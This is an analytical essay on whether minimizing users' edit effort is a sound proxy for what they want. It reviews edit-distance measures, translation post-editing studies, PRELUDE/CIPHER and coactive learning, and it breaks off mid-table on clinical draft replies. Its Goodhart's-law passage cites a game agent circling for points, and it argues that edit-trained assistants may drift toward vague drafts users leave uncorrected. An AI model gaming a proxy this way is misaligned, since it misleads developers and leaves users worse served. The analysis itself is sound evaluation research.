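# Is minimizing user edit effort a sound proxy for giving users what they want?

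## What is edit effort, and what could it stand in for?

Edit effort is the work a person does to turn a machine-made draft into something they are willing to use. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant for a short email and gets "Please send the report by Friday". The manager changes it to "Please send me the report by Thursday" and sends it. The software has both versions and can compute how much they differ without asking the manager anything. A developer can judge the assistant by that difference, or train the assistant to make it smaller. But a smaller difference may not mean that the manager got what they wanted.

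Developers have practical reasons to measure edit effort. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, give the example of a company that drafts its customer emails with a language model. Its developers can see how much work remains for people by measuring how much staff still change the drafts. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, go further and make low edit effort the assistant's goal. Each time the user edits a draft, the assistant receives a penalty equal to the distance between the draft and the edited version, and it should keep the total penalty low over many drafts. Edit effort then serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about.

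### Counting the edits

The usual count is edit distance, in particular Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. The manager made two word-level edits, inserting "me" and substituting "Thursday" for "Friday". Two edits change a larger share of a short email than of a long one, so researchers often divide the count by the text's length. The final text here has seven words, which gives 2/7, or about 0.29.

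The size of an edit depends on the unit used to count it. O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, counts characters, and gets a distance of one between "drink" and "drunk" and six between "He drinks" and "He is drinking". By that count, the manager's correction takes seven edits: three to add "me" and a space, and four to change "Friday" to "Thursday". Gao and colleagues count tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Neither unit gives extra weight to the change of day, although a wrong deadline can do far more damage than a missing "me".

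Levenshtein distance also works badly for moved text, because it has no operation for moving. Suppose the draft reads "Please send the report by Friday. I am away next week." and the user puts the second sentence first. The words are all the same, but the shortest sequence of edits is to delete the last five words and insert them at the start, which makes ten edits in an eleven-word text. Devatine and Abraham point to swapped paragraphs, where the same thing happens on a larger scale.

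In machine translation, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, dealt with this by adding a fourth operation, the shift, which moves a run of words of any length over any distance for the price of one edit. Their measure is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. In the form now common it is

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / (number of words in the corrected text)

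For the two swapped sentences HTER is 1/11, where Levenshtein distance divided by length is 10/11. One edit may be too cheap for moving a whole paragraph, and Snover and colleagues concede that the flat price is somewhat arbitrary. Their original denominator was also different. They divided by the average length of independent translations of the same sentence, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise favor long corrections to bring the score down. (Replacing a superfluous word costs one edit and so does deleting it, but replacing it leaves one more word to divide by.)

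A good machine translation can score poorly when it is compared with a translation that somebody else wrote independently. Snover and colleagues give the example of a fluent output, "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times", which needs four edits to match a thirteen-word reference, a score of 31%, although the only meaning it lacks is the word "American". HTER is "human-targeted" because a person instead corrects the system's own output until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the score counts the edits between the output and that corrected version. On 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems, this lowered the average rate from 49.6% to 33.5%.

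That figure depended on the annotators as well as on the translations. Snover and colleagues coached them to find the smallest sufficient correction, and warn that scores are much higher when annotators edit without trying to minimize changes. A second round of checking raised the scores slightly, because the first annotators had tended to leave small errors uncorrected. Someone fixing an email has neither the coaching nor the second check, so they may rewrite a sentence that was fine or miss an error.

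### Effort, and what else a log can hold

Edit distance measures how much two texts differ, not how much work it took to change one into the other. The translation scholar Hans-Peter Krings divided the effort of post-editing, which means correcting a machine-made draft until it is fit for use, into three kinds. Technical effort is the keystrokes and changes made, temporal effort is the time taken, and cognitive effort is the mental work of reading, checking and deciding. In the email, typing "Thursday" takes a couple of seconds, but finding out that Friday is too late may take ten minutes with a calendar. If a manager spends the same ten minutes checking and concludes that Friday was right, the edit distance is zero.

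Measuring edit effort more fully requires recording more than the text before and after editing. For *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) logged the keystrokes, editing times and pauses of 18 professional translators. Cognitive effort can't be measured directly, so Nunes Vieira (2017), in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, estimated it from eye movements and the translators' own ratings on a nine-point scale. Edit distance measures only technical effort, and only part of it, because it misses a sentence that the user types and then deletes. How closely it tracks editing time has to be tested empirically.

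Many products log coarser measures, such as acceptance rate (the share of displayed suggestions that the user accepts), retention (how much of an accepted suggestion remains after a set time, say ten minutes), and the share of drafts left unedited. *MindCopilot* (2026), a framework for evaluating how people and language models write together, combines a form of acceptance rate with an edit distance for the changes made after acceptance. The reasoning is that a useful suggestion meets the user's unstated criteria and takes little mental effort to work in.

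These rates reflect the users as well as the drafts. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026), 117 teachers reviewed 1,349 pieces of AI-written feedback and accepted 77.8% of them unchanged. Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of the pieces they saw, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds. The most active tenth may have received worse drafts, but it seems at least as likely that they had different standards or more time. The overall rate isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

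A more basic problem is that the size of a correction doesn't reliably show its importance. In *Estimating post-editing effort*, Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019) give the example of a machine translation that tells readers to buy a product when the original told them not to. Fixing it takes a one-word edit. They compare it with a garbled sentence about battery life that any reader could understand but that needs at least five word edits, and so rates worse by edit count than the dangerous one.

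### Four things a user might want

Whether edit effort is a good proxy depends on what it is a proxy for, and "what users want" is ambiguous. The manager from the earlier example now needs the report for a board meeting on Thursday morning. The assistant drafts an overly formal email asking for it by Thursday evening. The manager dislikes the tone but is busy, doesn't notice that the deadline is too late, and sends the draft unchanged. The colleague happens to finish early and delivers the report on Tuesday. The edit distance is zero, but whether the manager got what they wanted depends on which sense of "want" is meant.

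If the phrase means feeling satisfied on finishing, then the user didn't really get what they wanted, since they sent a text they found stiff. Philosophers use "satisfaction" differently. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explains that a preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels anything about it.

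If "what users want" means the preference that their behavior reveals, the answer is yes, because the manager could have rewritten the email and chose to send it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists revealed preferences among the things an AI system could serve, but notes that they are hard to infer because the same behavior fits many different goals. A manager who loves stiff emails would have done the same. The choice shows only that the manager preferred sending the draft then to spending another two minutes on it.

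The answer is no if the phrase means what the manager would have preferred after noticing everything. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls this an informed preference. He gives the example of a pneumonia patient who asks for the wrong drug because he falsely believes it is the best one. The patient's informed preference is for the drug that works, even though his actual preference is for the one he asked for. Critics object that nobody can observe an informed preference, and that deciding which information counts already involves a value judgment. Fumagalli replies that the standard requires only accurate information and considered judgment, not perfect information and unlimited reasoning power. This more modest standard can often be tested on a draft by pointing to "Thursday evening" and asking the manager whether they would have changed it.

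Finally, the phrase can mean the result the manager was after, which was to have the report before the meeting, and which they got by luck. Harsanyi distinguishes achieving an outcome from merely believing that one has, and says people want real success and respect rather than the illusion of them. The result a user was after is still narrower than what Gabriel calls interest, which is whatever is objectively best for a person, whether or not they are pursuing it.

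Edits and acceptances are behavior, so they are closest to revealed preference, and inferring any of the other three from them takes an argument. Fumagalli cites one condition under which preferences are good evidence of what benefits people, namely that they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how. Similarly, edits should be good evidence about a draft when the person is trying to make it serve their purpose and can tell whether it does. Designers of recommender systems, which choose what people see online, face the same problem with clicks. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on those systems still lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

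The four meanings diverge in experiments as well as in invented emails. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then edited AI-written versions until these reflected their views. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. But separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs were which, judged the writers about 4.5 points more politically extreme on a 100-point scale when reading the AI versions, an effect most writers had said they did not want.

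One explanation is that the writers did not know about the distortion. Röttger and colleagues tested this by warning a new group that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, and the warning had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. They conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That conclusion may be a little strong, because a writer who gets a general warning may still not know which sentence in their own paragraph is the problem. Alternatively, writers may accept some distortion in return for clearer prose, in which case their informed preference might favor the AI text after all. When the researchers used trained scoring models to steer the AI toward drafts that distorted less, users accepted those drafts less often.

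Satisfaction on finishing is also hard to interpret. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants often called the AI's first drafts poor and made only incremental changes, yet still reported ownership of the result and satisfaction with it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. They felt that the edited texts represented their personal style, but a model that measures writing style placed those texts closer to the AI's writing than to what they wrote unaided. Whether that is a failure depends on which of the four one cares about and whether the recipient would notice.

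### Two tests of the proxy

Once we have chosen a target, there are two separate questions to ask about edit effort, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the other.

Researchers can test whether edit effort tracks what users want when nobody optimizes for it. They collect drafts from systems that haven't been trained on edits, record the users' corrections, and get a more trusted measure of what the users wanted, such as an expert's check for errors or a record of whether an email achieved its purpose. Edit effort passes this test if the drafts with fewer edits also do better on the trusted measure. Researchers call this kind of comparison meta-evaluation.

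A correlation between edit effort and the target across existing drafts doesn't show that edit effort will still track the target once developers train or select a system to reduce edits. Testing that requires reducing edits and checking whether the trusted measure goes up. Users edit ordinary drafts largely because something is wrong with them, so fewer errors and fewer edits go together. But training on edits rewards anything that lowers the count, including vagueness. For example, "Please send the report soon" gives the manager no date to correct. Drafts like that might be too rare in an untrained system to disturb the correlation, but common in a trained one.

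This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gabriel gives the example of an AI agent that researchers trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. It circled collecting points and never finished the race. He adds that even an almost-right proxy can produce disastrous results when fully optimized. The law doesn't quantify this tendency, so a proxy might work when a developer uses it to choose between two finished assistants but fail when an assistant trains on it for months.

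The answers can also differ by target. Users send a draft with an error they don't notice as readily as a correct one. A system could therefore keep improving on revealed preference while getting worse on informed preference, and the edit log would look the same as if it were improving on both.

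## Why expect fewer edits to mean a better-served user?

People usually change a draft because something in it doesn't suit them. If they change a new assistant's drafts less than the old one's, the natural explanation is that the new drafts suit them better. This argument looks even stronger when you compare edits with other feedback a developer could collect.

The standard way to tune a language model to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators pick the better of two responses. Annotators are expensive, and developers usually have to check their work. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that edits come free, because people make them anyway to get a text they need. Users also have a stake in the result. An annotator who picks the worse of two emails loses nothing, but a manager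 whose email asks for a report too late may have to do without it.

An edit is also more specific than a rating. If the manager changes "Friday" to "Thursday" in "Please send the report by Friday", the developer learns which word was wrong and what should replace it, whereas a thumbs-down would show only that something was wrong.

Users often couldn't have supplied this information in a prompt, because they don't know their own preferences well enough. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) described writing situations to 50 people and collected 750 choices about when they would rather have AI drafting help. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no bearing on their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the text would take to write. Predictions based on what people said were right 57.7%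 of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their choices. The gap is small, and the study concerns when people want a draft rather than how they edit one, but it does favor inferring preferences from people's behavior over asking them.

Finally, editing takes time and effort. If an assistant saves the manager two minutes of typing on an equally good email, the manager is better off, whatever the edits reveal about preferences, but it is hard to know whether the email is equally good.

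### How PRELUDE and CIPHER learn from edits

The idea of penalizing a language-model assistant for its users' edits comes from PRELUDE ("preference learning from user's direct edits"), the framework of Gao and colleagues. In round t the user supplies a context xₜ, such as notes for an email, the agent writes a draft yₜ, and the user edits it to yₜ′. The penalty for the round is

cₜ = Δ(yₜ, yₜ′)

where Δ is the edit distance in tokens. There is no separate training phase, since every use of the assistant produces an edit to learn from.

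PRELUDE adds the hypothesis that, in each context, a latent preference drives all of a user's edits. This preference is something the user wants but hasn't told the system, and it can be described in words, such as "bullet points, brief". Gao and colleagues assume that an agent that guesses the preference correctly will get the fewest edits possible. They concede that this minimum may not be zero, because the model may follow the preference badly or the user may edit inconsistently.

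CIPHER is their algorithm for guessing the preference. It keeps a list of past contexts, each with a description of what the user seemed to want there, and handles a new request as follows:

1. It retrieves the stored contexts most similar to the new one (Gao and colleagues tried one and five).
2. If it has retrieved several, a language model merges their descriptions into one.
3. The language model writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
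4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit distance is at or below a small threshold, CIPHER stores the description it has just used alongside the new context. If the distance is larger, the language model proposes a preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores that instead.

Retrieval lets the same person be casual with friends and formal with superiors. The language model never changes, so this takes much less compute than training a separate model for each user. The user can also read the stored descriptions and correct them.

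The last step uses a threshold because a language model prompted to explain a missing edit will output that the user has no preference, when the draft may have matched the preference well. CIPHER therefore treats a nearly unedited draft as confirmation of the description used to write it. But if the manager is in a hurry and sends a stiff email unchanged, CIPHER will store the description that produced the stiffness as a learned preference and use it again for the next similar email. Such uncorrected faults may be common, since Röttger and colleagues found edits so much rarer and smaller than expected that they changed their planned analysis.

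Explaining a large edit is difficult too. The manager may have changed "Friday" to "Thursday" because of one board meeting, so storing a preference for Thursday deadlines would be a mistake. Gao and colleagues found that the most common problem in CIPHER's failures on summaries was inferring the preference from the edit. For example, the model often missed that the user wanted short sentences, even though it could compare the draft with the edited version.

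### What PRELUDE's experiments found

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on a simulated user, played by the language model GPT-4. They gave this user a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. GPT-4 first judged whether a draft satisfied the preference and edited it only if it did not. Without that first step, GPT-4 edited every draft, even those that were already right. Each test ran for 200 rounds, and the table gives the total edit distance in tokens, averaged over three runs.

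| Agent | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best competing method | 38,560 | 24,292 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent that knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Gao and colleagues report that their method cut edit effort by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with an agent that learns nothing. Compared with the best competing method, the cuts were about 14% and 65%. Two of the competing methods learned a single preference for all types of document, and on summaries both needed more edits than the agent that learned nothing, so a wrong guess about the user can lead to more editing than no guess.

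The last row matters most for the proxy because it shows that when an agent knows what this user wants, its text needs few edits. However, the design makes that result almost inevitable, because the simulated user only edits texts to match a written preference, never gets tired or busy, and wants nothing beyond that preference.

Even so, the version of CIPHER with the fewest edits wasn't always the one that inferred preferences most accurately. Gao and colleagues also measured how often an inferred description was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for other document types. On emails, the version with the lowest edit distance scored lowest on this measure (36%, where chance is 25%), and the version with the highest edit distance scored highest (49%). These differences are small next to the variation between runs, so they are poor evidence that fewer edits go with less accurate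 inference, but they don't show the opposite either. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) later tested the relationship directly.

In a small human evaluation, seven people from the researchers' own network compared 15 pairs of summaries, one by CIPHER and one by the best competing method. The majority chose CIPHER's summary in 11 of the 15 pairs, a result at least that good being about 6% likely by chance. The judges were asked to imagine that they preferred a given style, so their votes measure how well a summary fits an assigned preference, not the judge's own. In a second exercise, three people edited a mixed set of 20 summaries to fit given styles, without knowing which agent had written which. The total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the agent that knew the preference. People therefore edited the better-informed agent's summaries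 less, at least when they had instructions to check for a specific style.

Later research still aims to infer preferences but relies less on edits. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* uses samples of the user's writing, and *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tries to change the model's internal activity rather than its prompt.

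Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified PRELUDE with simulated users and with 30 people. After a single round with the simulated users, two preference-learning methods beat an assistant that learned nothing. With people, one method brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other did, but participants in that group had mostly deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had helped. These findings are a reason to discount results from simulated users, though they don't directly test CIPHER because the experiment left out its retrieval step.

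### Training the model itself on edits

CIPHER changes only the prompt. Misra and colleagues instead train the model on a log of past edits, and they observe that the same edit can serve as a demonstration, a preference or a penalty. In the manager's case, the model can learn to imitate the final email, to rate the final email above the draft, or to avoid drafts that lead to an edit distance of two. Imitation works best if the final email is close to ideal. Learning a preference requires only that the final email be better than the draft, which is a safer assumption when users fix one or two things and stop.

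To compare these methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user in context x turns the draft y into y′, and let π\*(y | x) be the probability that the optimal policy writes y. (A policy is a rule for producing texts, in this case a language model.) They assume what they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

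The more the optimal policy favors one text over another, the more likely users are to edit toward it rather than away from it. If the optimal policy writes the Thursday email four times as often as the Friday email, the manager is four times as likely to change Friday to Thursday as Thursday to Friday.

They also assume that the user will turn any draft into the optimal policy's single most probable text with probability at least γ. One round of editing therefore closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the assistant's texts and the optimal policy's. If γ is 0.2, a model that perfectly imitates the edited texts may still have 80% of the gap left, and more data of the same kind won't necessarily remove it. The guarantee for preference learning has no such leftover term, but it requires the log to cover a wide enough range of texts.

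Misra and colleagues tested this on summaries and emails adapted from PRELUDE, again with language models as users. A "strong" user edited each draft for every hidden preference, while a "weak" user picked only a few each time. They trained models on edits from each kind of user, then measured how much a strong user edited 200 new drafts. The figures below are edit distances divided by draft length, so lower is better.

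| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation helped a lot with a strong user and hardly at all with a weak one, matching the theory. On emails, the difference was small. No method was best in every setting. The last method, which tries the three trained models on the user and moves toward whichever gets the fewest edits, had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but only slightly. The broad pattern held when a different language model simulated the user.

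Misra and colleagues analyzed direct training on edit cost but didn't run it, because it was too hard to implement. That method is the most relevant to whether edit cost remains a sound proxy once a model is optimized to reduce it. They also left a study with people to future work, and the only measure of success in the table is edit distance itself.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems would support the proxy if "optimal" meant "what the user wants". But Misra and colleagues define the optimal policy by edit cost:

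π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the original model, c(x, y) is the average edit distance when a user receives y, and β controls how closely the new policy must stay to the original. The optimal policy raises the original model's probabilities for texts that people edit little. Suppose a manager would never edit "Please send the report soon". Its average edit distance is zero, so the optimal policy gives it a higher probability than an email with a date that the manager would polish, even if the original model found both equally probable. The theorems show how to reduce edits but don't establish that the user wants the result.

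The assumption about γ might seem to rule such cases out. Suppose a manager would never replace a date with "soon" but lets "soon" stand when the assistant writes it. Whichever email is optimal, the assumption requires some chance that the manager would edit the other into it. This manager would make neither edit, so the assumption excludes them, along with anyone else who never fixes a particular fault.

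The theorem about learning from edit cost doesn't need the balance equation or the minimum γ, so it can apply to the careless manager. But it guarantees only a low edit cost, which the vague email already has. The guarantees for imitation and preference learning assume more about the user and don't apply to this manager.

Misra and colleagues construct a user who satisfies both assumptions. This user writes the optimal text with some probability and otherwise picks at random from all possible texts, even when the draft was optimal. The example proves that the assumptions are consistent, but real people don't edit like that.

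### Asking only that an edit improve the draft

An older approach avoids defining success by edit distance. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, assume that each result has some value to the user, U, which the system never observes. The user's correction ȳ need not be ideal. It only has to be better than the draft y by some fraction α of the possible improvement:

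U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α · (U(y\*) − U(y)) − ξ

where y\* is the best possible result and the slack ξ allows for corrections that fall short. If the draft is worth 40, the best email is worth 100 and α is 0.2, the correction should add at least 12. In the journal version, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, describe the user as choosing the best option among those they happen to consider, which seems a fair description of someone fixing an email.

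Their simplest algorithm gives each feature of a result a weight. After a user corrects a result, it raises the weights of features the corrected version has more of and lowers the weights of those it has less of. The algorithm does not directly use the size of the edit. If the user changes nothing, the weights stay the same, whereas CIPHER would count the unedited draft as confirmation.

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure failure by regret, the average difference in value between the best possible result and the one the system gave. Over T rounds they prove that

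regret ≤ (average slack) / α + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

where w\* holds the user's true weights and R limits the size of the features. The second term halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The first term stays unless users get better at correcting. In the example, a manager who misses the problem and changes nothing adds no value, so the slack is 12. Dividing by 0.2 gives 60, which is the whole difference between the draft and the best email. For a draft that the user wrongly leaves alone, the guarantee is therefore empty.

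Unlike the balance equation, the assumption behind coactive learning has been tested on people. Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from an earlier experiment in which 16 students answered ten questions with Google. For each search, they built a new ranking by moving the results the student clicked to the top. Judged by five assessors' relevance rankings, the new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks hadn't changed the order. The corrections remained accurate for students who had received the top ten results in reverse order. Still, clicking takes less effort than rewriting a sentence, so people may correct search results more readily than drafts.

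In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models, with a second, "expert" model as the editor. The first model learned even when the editor replaced only the last five tokens of a summary. It also kept improving even though, by the end, more than 35% of the edits on summaries and more than 45% on assistant tasks made the text worse. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on ordinary comparisons between two of its own outputs. Tucker and colleagues attribute the advantage to the editor's ability to introduce better text than the model would produce by itself.

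This robustness to bad edits is encouraging, but the bad edits arose mostly when the expert couldn't find an improvement or when the researchers injected them at random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many edits. But someone who consistently overlooks vague deadlines never makes the edits that would teach the model to fix them.

### What the case depends on

The full case for minimizing edit effort depends on these assumptions. Coactive learning doesn't need the ones about unedited drafts and the size of edits.

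1. The user is editing for their own purpose and can judge whether the draft serves it.
2. The user notices what is wrong.
3. The user can fix what they notice and finds it worth the effort. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) uses a strong version of this, in which the user can improve any result that isn't optimal, apart from occasional mistakes.
4. The user's changes make the draft better, at least on average.
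5. If the user leaves a draft alone, they approve of it. CIPHER relies on this whenever it treats a missing edit as confirmation.
6. A larger edit means that the draft served the user worse. Any system that uses edit distance as a penalty needs this, although changing one wrong date can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.
7. The edits reflect preferences that will apply to later drafts, not facts that apply once, like the date of a board meeting.
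8. Seeing the draft doesn't change what the user would otherwise have wanted. Gröner and Chiou note that people who start from a finished summary may settle for an acceptable text instead of the best one.
9. The other assumptions still hold after the system has trained on edits. This is harder than it sounds, because training on edits removes the faults that users correct and leaves the ones they don't.

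## Does edit distance measure the effort people actually spend?

Translation is a good field in which to test this, because translators' software can log every keystroke and the time spent on each sentence. If edit distance measures effort, the sentences translators change most should also take them longest.

### Edits against the clock

Scarton and colleagues tested this on 1,047 segments, each about a sentence long, that 41 machine translation systems had translated from English into Spanish. Five professional translators corrected every segment while software recorded their keystrokes and time. Long segments take longer to correct whatever their quality, so the researchers divided the time by the number of words. They ranked the segments by time per word and by several other measures, and calculated the rank correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and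 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | Averages over all five translators | One translator, own time | One translator, time of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | .76 | .69 | .58 |
| HTER | .69 | .64 | .57 |
| Direct assessment | .52 | .44 | .53 |
| Edit rate against an independent reference | .30 | .25 | not reported |

The last two columns average the results for the individual translators. Direct assessment is a human rating, from 0 to 100, of how well a translation conveys the meaning. Crowd workers who did no editing gave the ratings here.

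The amount of editing clearly tracks the time people spend on it. HTER tracks time much better than the edit rate against a translation that somebody else wrote, so it matters that edits are measured against a correction of the draft itself. Keystroke counts track time better still, probably because they include text that a translator typed and then deleted.

Scarton and colleagues ranked the segments from lowest to highest HTER, split the ranking in two at every possible point, and compared the time per word on each side. On average, the less edited side took 53% as much time per word as the more edited side. A perfect ranking would have given 39%, and a random one about 100%. A project manager could therefore use HTER to separate easy sentences from hard ones, but with a fair number of mistakes.

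HTER is less useful for comparing people. One translator averaged 2.4 seconds per word and another 3.7, although they edited about the same amount (HTER of 0.27 and 0.25). The right-hand column of the table also shows that one translator's edits predict other translators' time hardly better than a crowd rating does. Edit distance is only part of the reason, because how long a sentence takes depends a lot on who is correcting it. Even one translator's time has a correlation of only about .61 with the time of the other four.

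Time is itself only a rough guide to mental work. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma, 2021) looked for signs of mental work in translators' pauses. The analysis covers nine professionals who translated some news sentences into Hindi from scratch and corrected machine translations of others. For the corrected sentences, HTER correlated at .70 with keystrokes, .54 with time and .49 with the number of pauses longer than a second. It had almost no correlation with the average length of the pauses or with the length of the pause before the translator started work.

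The correlation with the number of pauses may arise partly because someone who makes more changes has more gaps between them. The opening pause is more interesting because the translator spends it reading the original and the draft and deciding what to do. It lasted about 37 seconds with a machine draft and 35 seconds without one. At the translators' average speed, correcting a 22-word sentence took roughly 80 seconds, so the opening pause may have been nearly half of that time. Pause length is a noisy measure, since a translator may be looking up a word or taking a break, but we seem to learn nothing about this part of the work from HTER.

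Developers usually want to compare systems rather than sentences, and edit distance is less closely linked to effort across systems. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) gave 15 professional translators Czech versions of eight English documents. The versions came from 13 machine translation systems of varying quality and from a human translator, and some documents were left in English to be translated from scratch. Translators made fewer changes to the output of better systems, but they didn't reliably finish sooner. Editing the output of one of the three least edited systems took 8.0 seconds per word, compared with 6.0 for translating from scratch and 5.1 for editing the output of the most heavily edited system.

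The figures for single systems are not very reliable. Each version of a document apparently went to just one translator, so a slow translator could make a good system look bad. Some translators also took breaks mid-document, so Zouhar and colleagues capped thinking time at ten seconds per word. The human translation needed the fewest edits and the least time, so a large enough difference in quality may affect both. But a company that chose among these systems by counting edits could easily have picked one whose output was slow to edit.

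### Moved and pasted text

Some of the mismatch comes from Levenshtein distance itself, which overstates the work of moving or pasting text. If the manager pastes a forty-word paragraph from the company's travel policy into an email, the distance rises by forty words, as if the manager had typed them all.

Devatine and Abraham propose a distance based on data compression. The compression method they use, called LZ77, reads a text from left to right and splits it into phrases, each of which is the longest stretch that has already appeared earlier in the text. Repetitive text needs few phrases. To compare a draft S with its edited version T, they join the two and count how many phrases the edited version adds:

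d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S)

Here LZ is the number of phrases, and S | T is the draft followed by the edited version. Swapping the two sentences in the earlier email example adds only about two phrases, because both sentences already appear in the draft, while the Levenshtein distance is ten.

Ideally, we would count the fewest operations that turn one text into the other, including moving, copying or deleting a whole passage. No known method does that efficiently for long texts, but the compression distance approximates it to within a constant factor, in time proportional to the length of the text. Deletion adds almost nothing to this distance. If the manager cuts the email down to its first sentence, the distance is small because the result is a single phrase from the draft. That matches the physical effort of the edit, but not the thought that may have gone into deciding what to cut.

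Compression alone doesn't solve the pasting problem, because the travel policy isn't in the draft. Devatine and Abraham therefore add the outside text to the draft before measuring, so that a paste counts as one long phrase. This works only if the developer knows what the user pasted from.

They tested the measure on 200 accounting questions in French. A language model answered each question without access to an expert's reference answer. Four accountants were then given the reference answers, and each corrected all 200 drafts, producing 800 timed edits. The table shows the correlation between each distance and editing time.

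| Distance | Draft only | Draft plus reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | .71 | .81 |
| Levenshtein | .68 | .59 |
| Translation edit rate | .42 | .28 |

Without the reference answer, compression is barely better than Levenshtein distance. Most of its advantage comes from detecting pasted text, which was common here because the accountants had the right answer in front of them. Translation edit rate may have done poorly partly because it divides by the length of the text, while the editing times appear to be totals, and longer answers take longer to correct.

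On the translation data from Scarton and colleagues, compression distance and Levenshtein distance performed about equally, with correlations between .55 and .73 depending on the translator. The editing tool didn't directly support moving blocks of text, so compression distance had little room to improve on Levenshtein. Devatine and Abraham also trained a simple model to predict keystrokes and time from a single distance. Compression distance explained 61% of the variation in keystrokes but only 22% of the variation in time, while Levenshtein distance explained 58% and 29%. A better distance can describe typing more accurately, but neither distance explained most of the variation in time.

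### Effort that leaves no edit

Edit distance leaves out the work of reading and checking drafts, and the best evidence on that work comes from hospitals. Patients send their doctors messages through online portals, and in many hospitals a language model now drafts the replies. The clinician sees the patient's message with the draft and can start from the draft or from a blank page. The system logs when the clinician opens the message, starts the reply and sends it, so researchers can separate the time before writing from the time spent writing.

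Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and 70 other physicians got none. Drafts increased reading time by 21.8%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. The changes in time were small in absolute terms, with median reading time rising from 26 to 31 seconds in the group that got drafts immediately. Physicians apparently wrote longer replies in about the same time, which is a gain only if patients want longer replies.

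A Dutch study shows where the time goes. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analyzed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen. The table gives median times in seconds. (Medians for the two stages don't add up to the median total.)

| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
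|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, at least 10% match with final reply | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft, less than 10% match | 54 | 100 | 171 |

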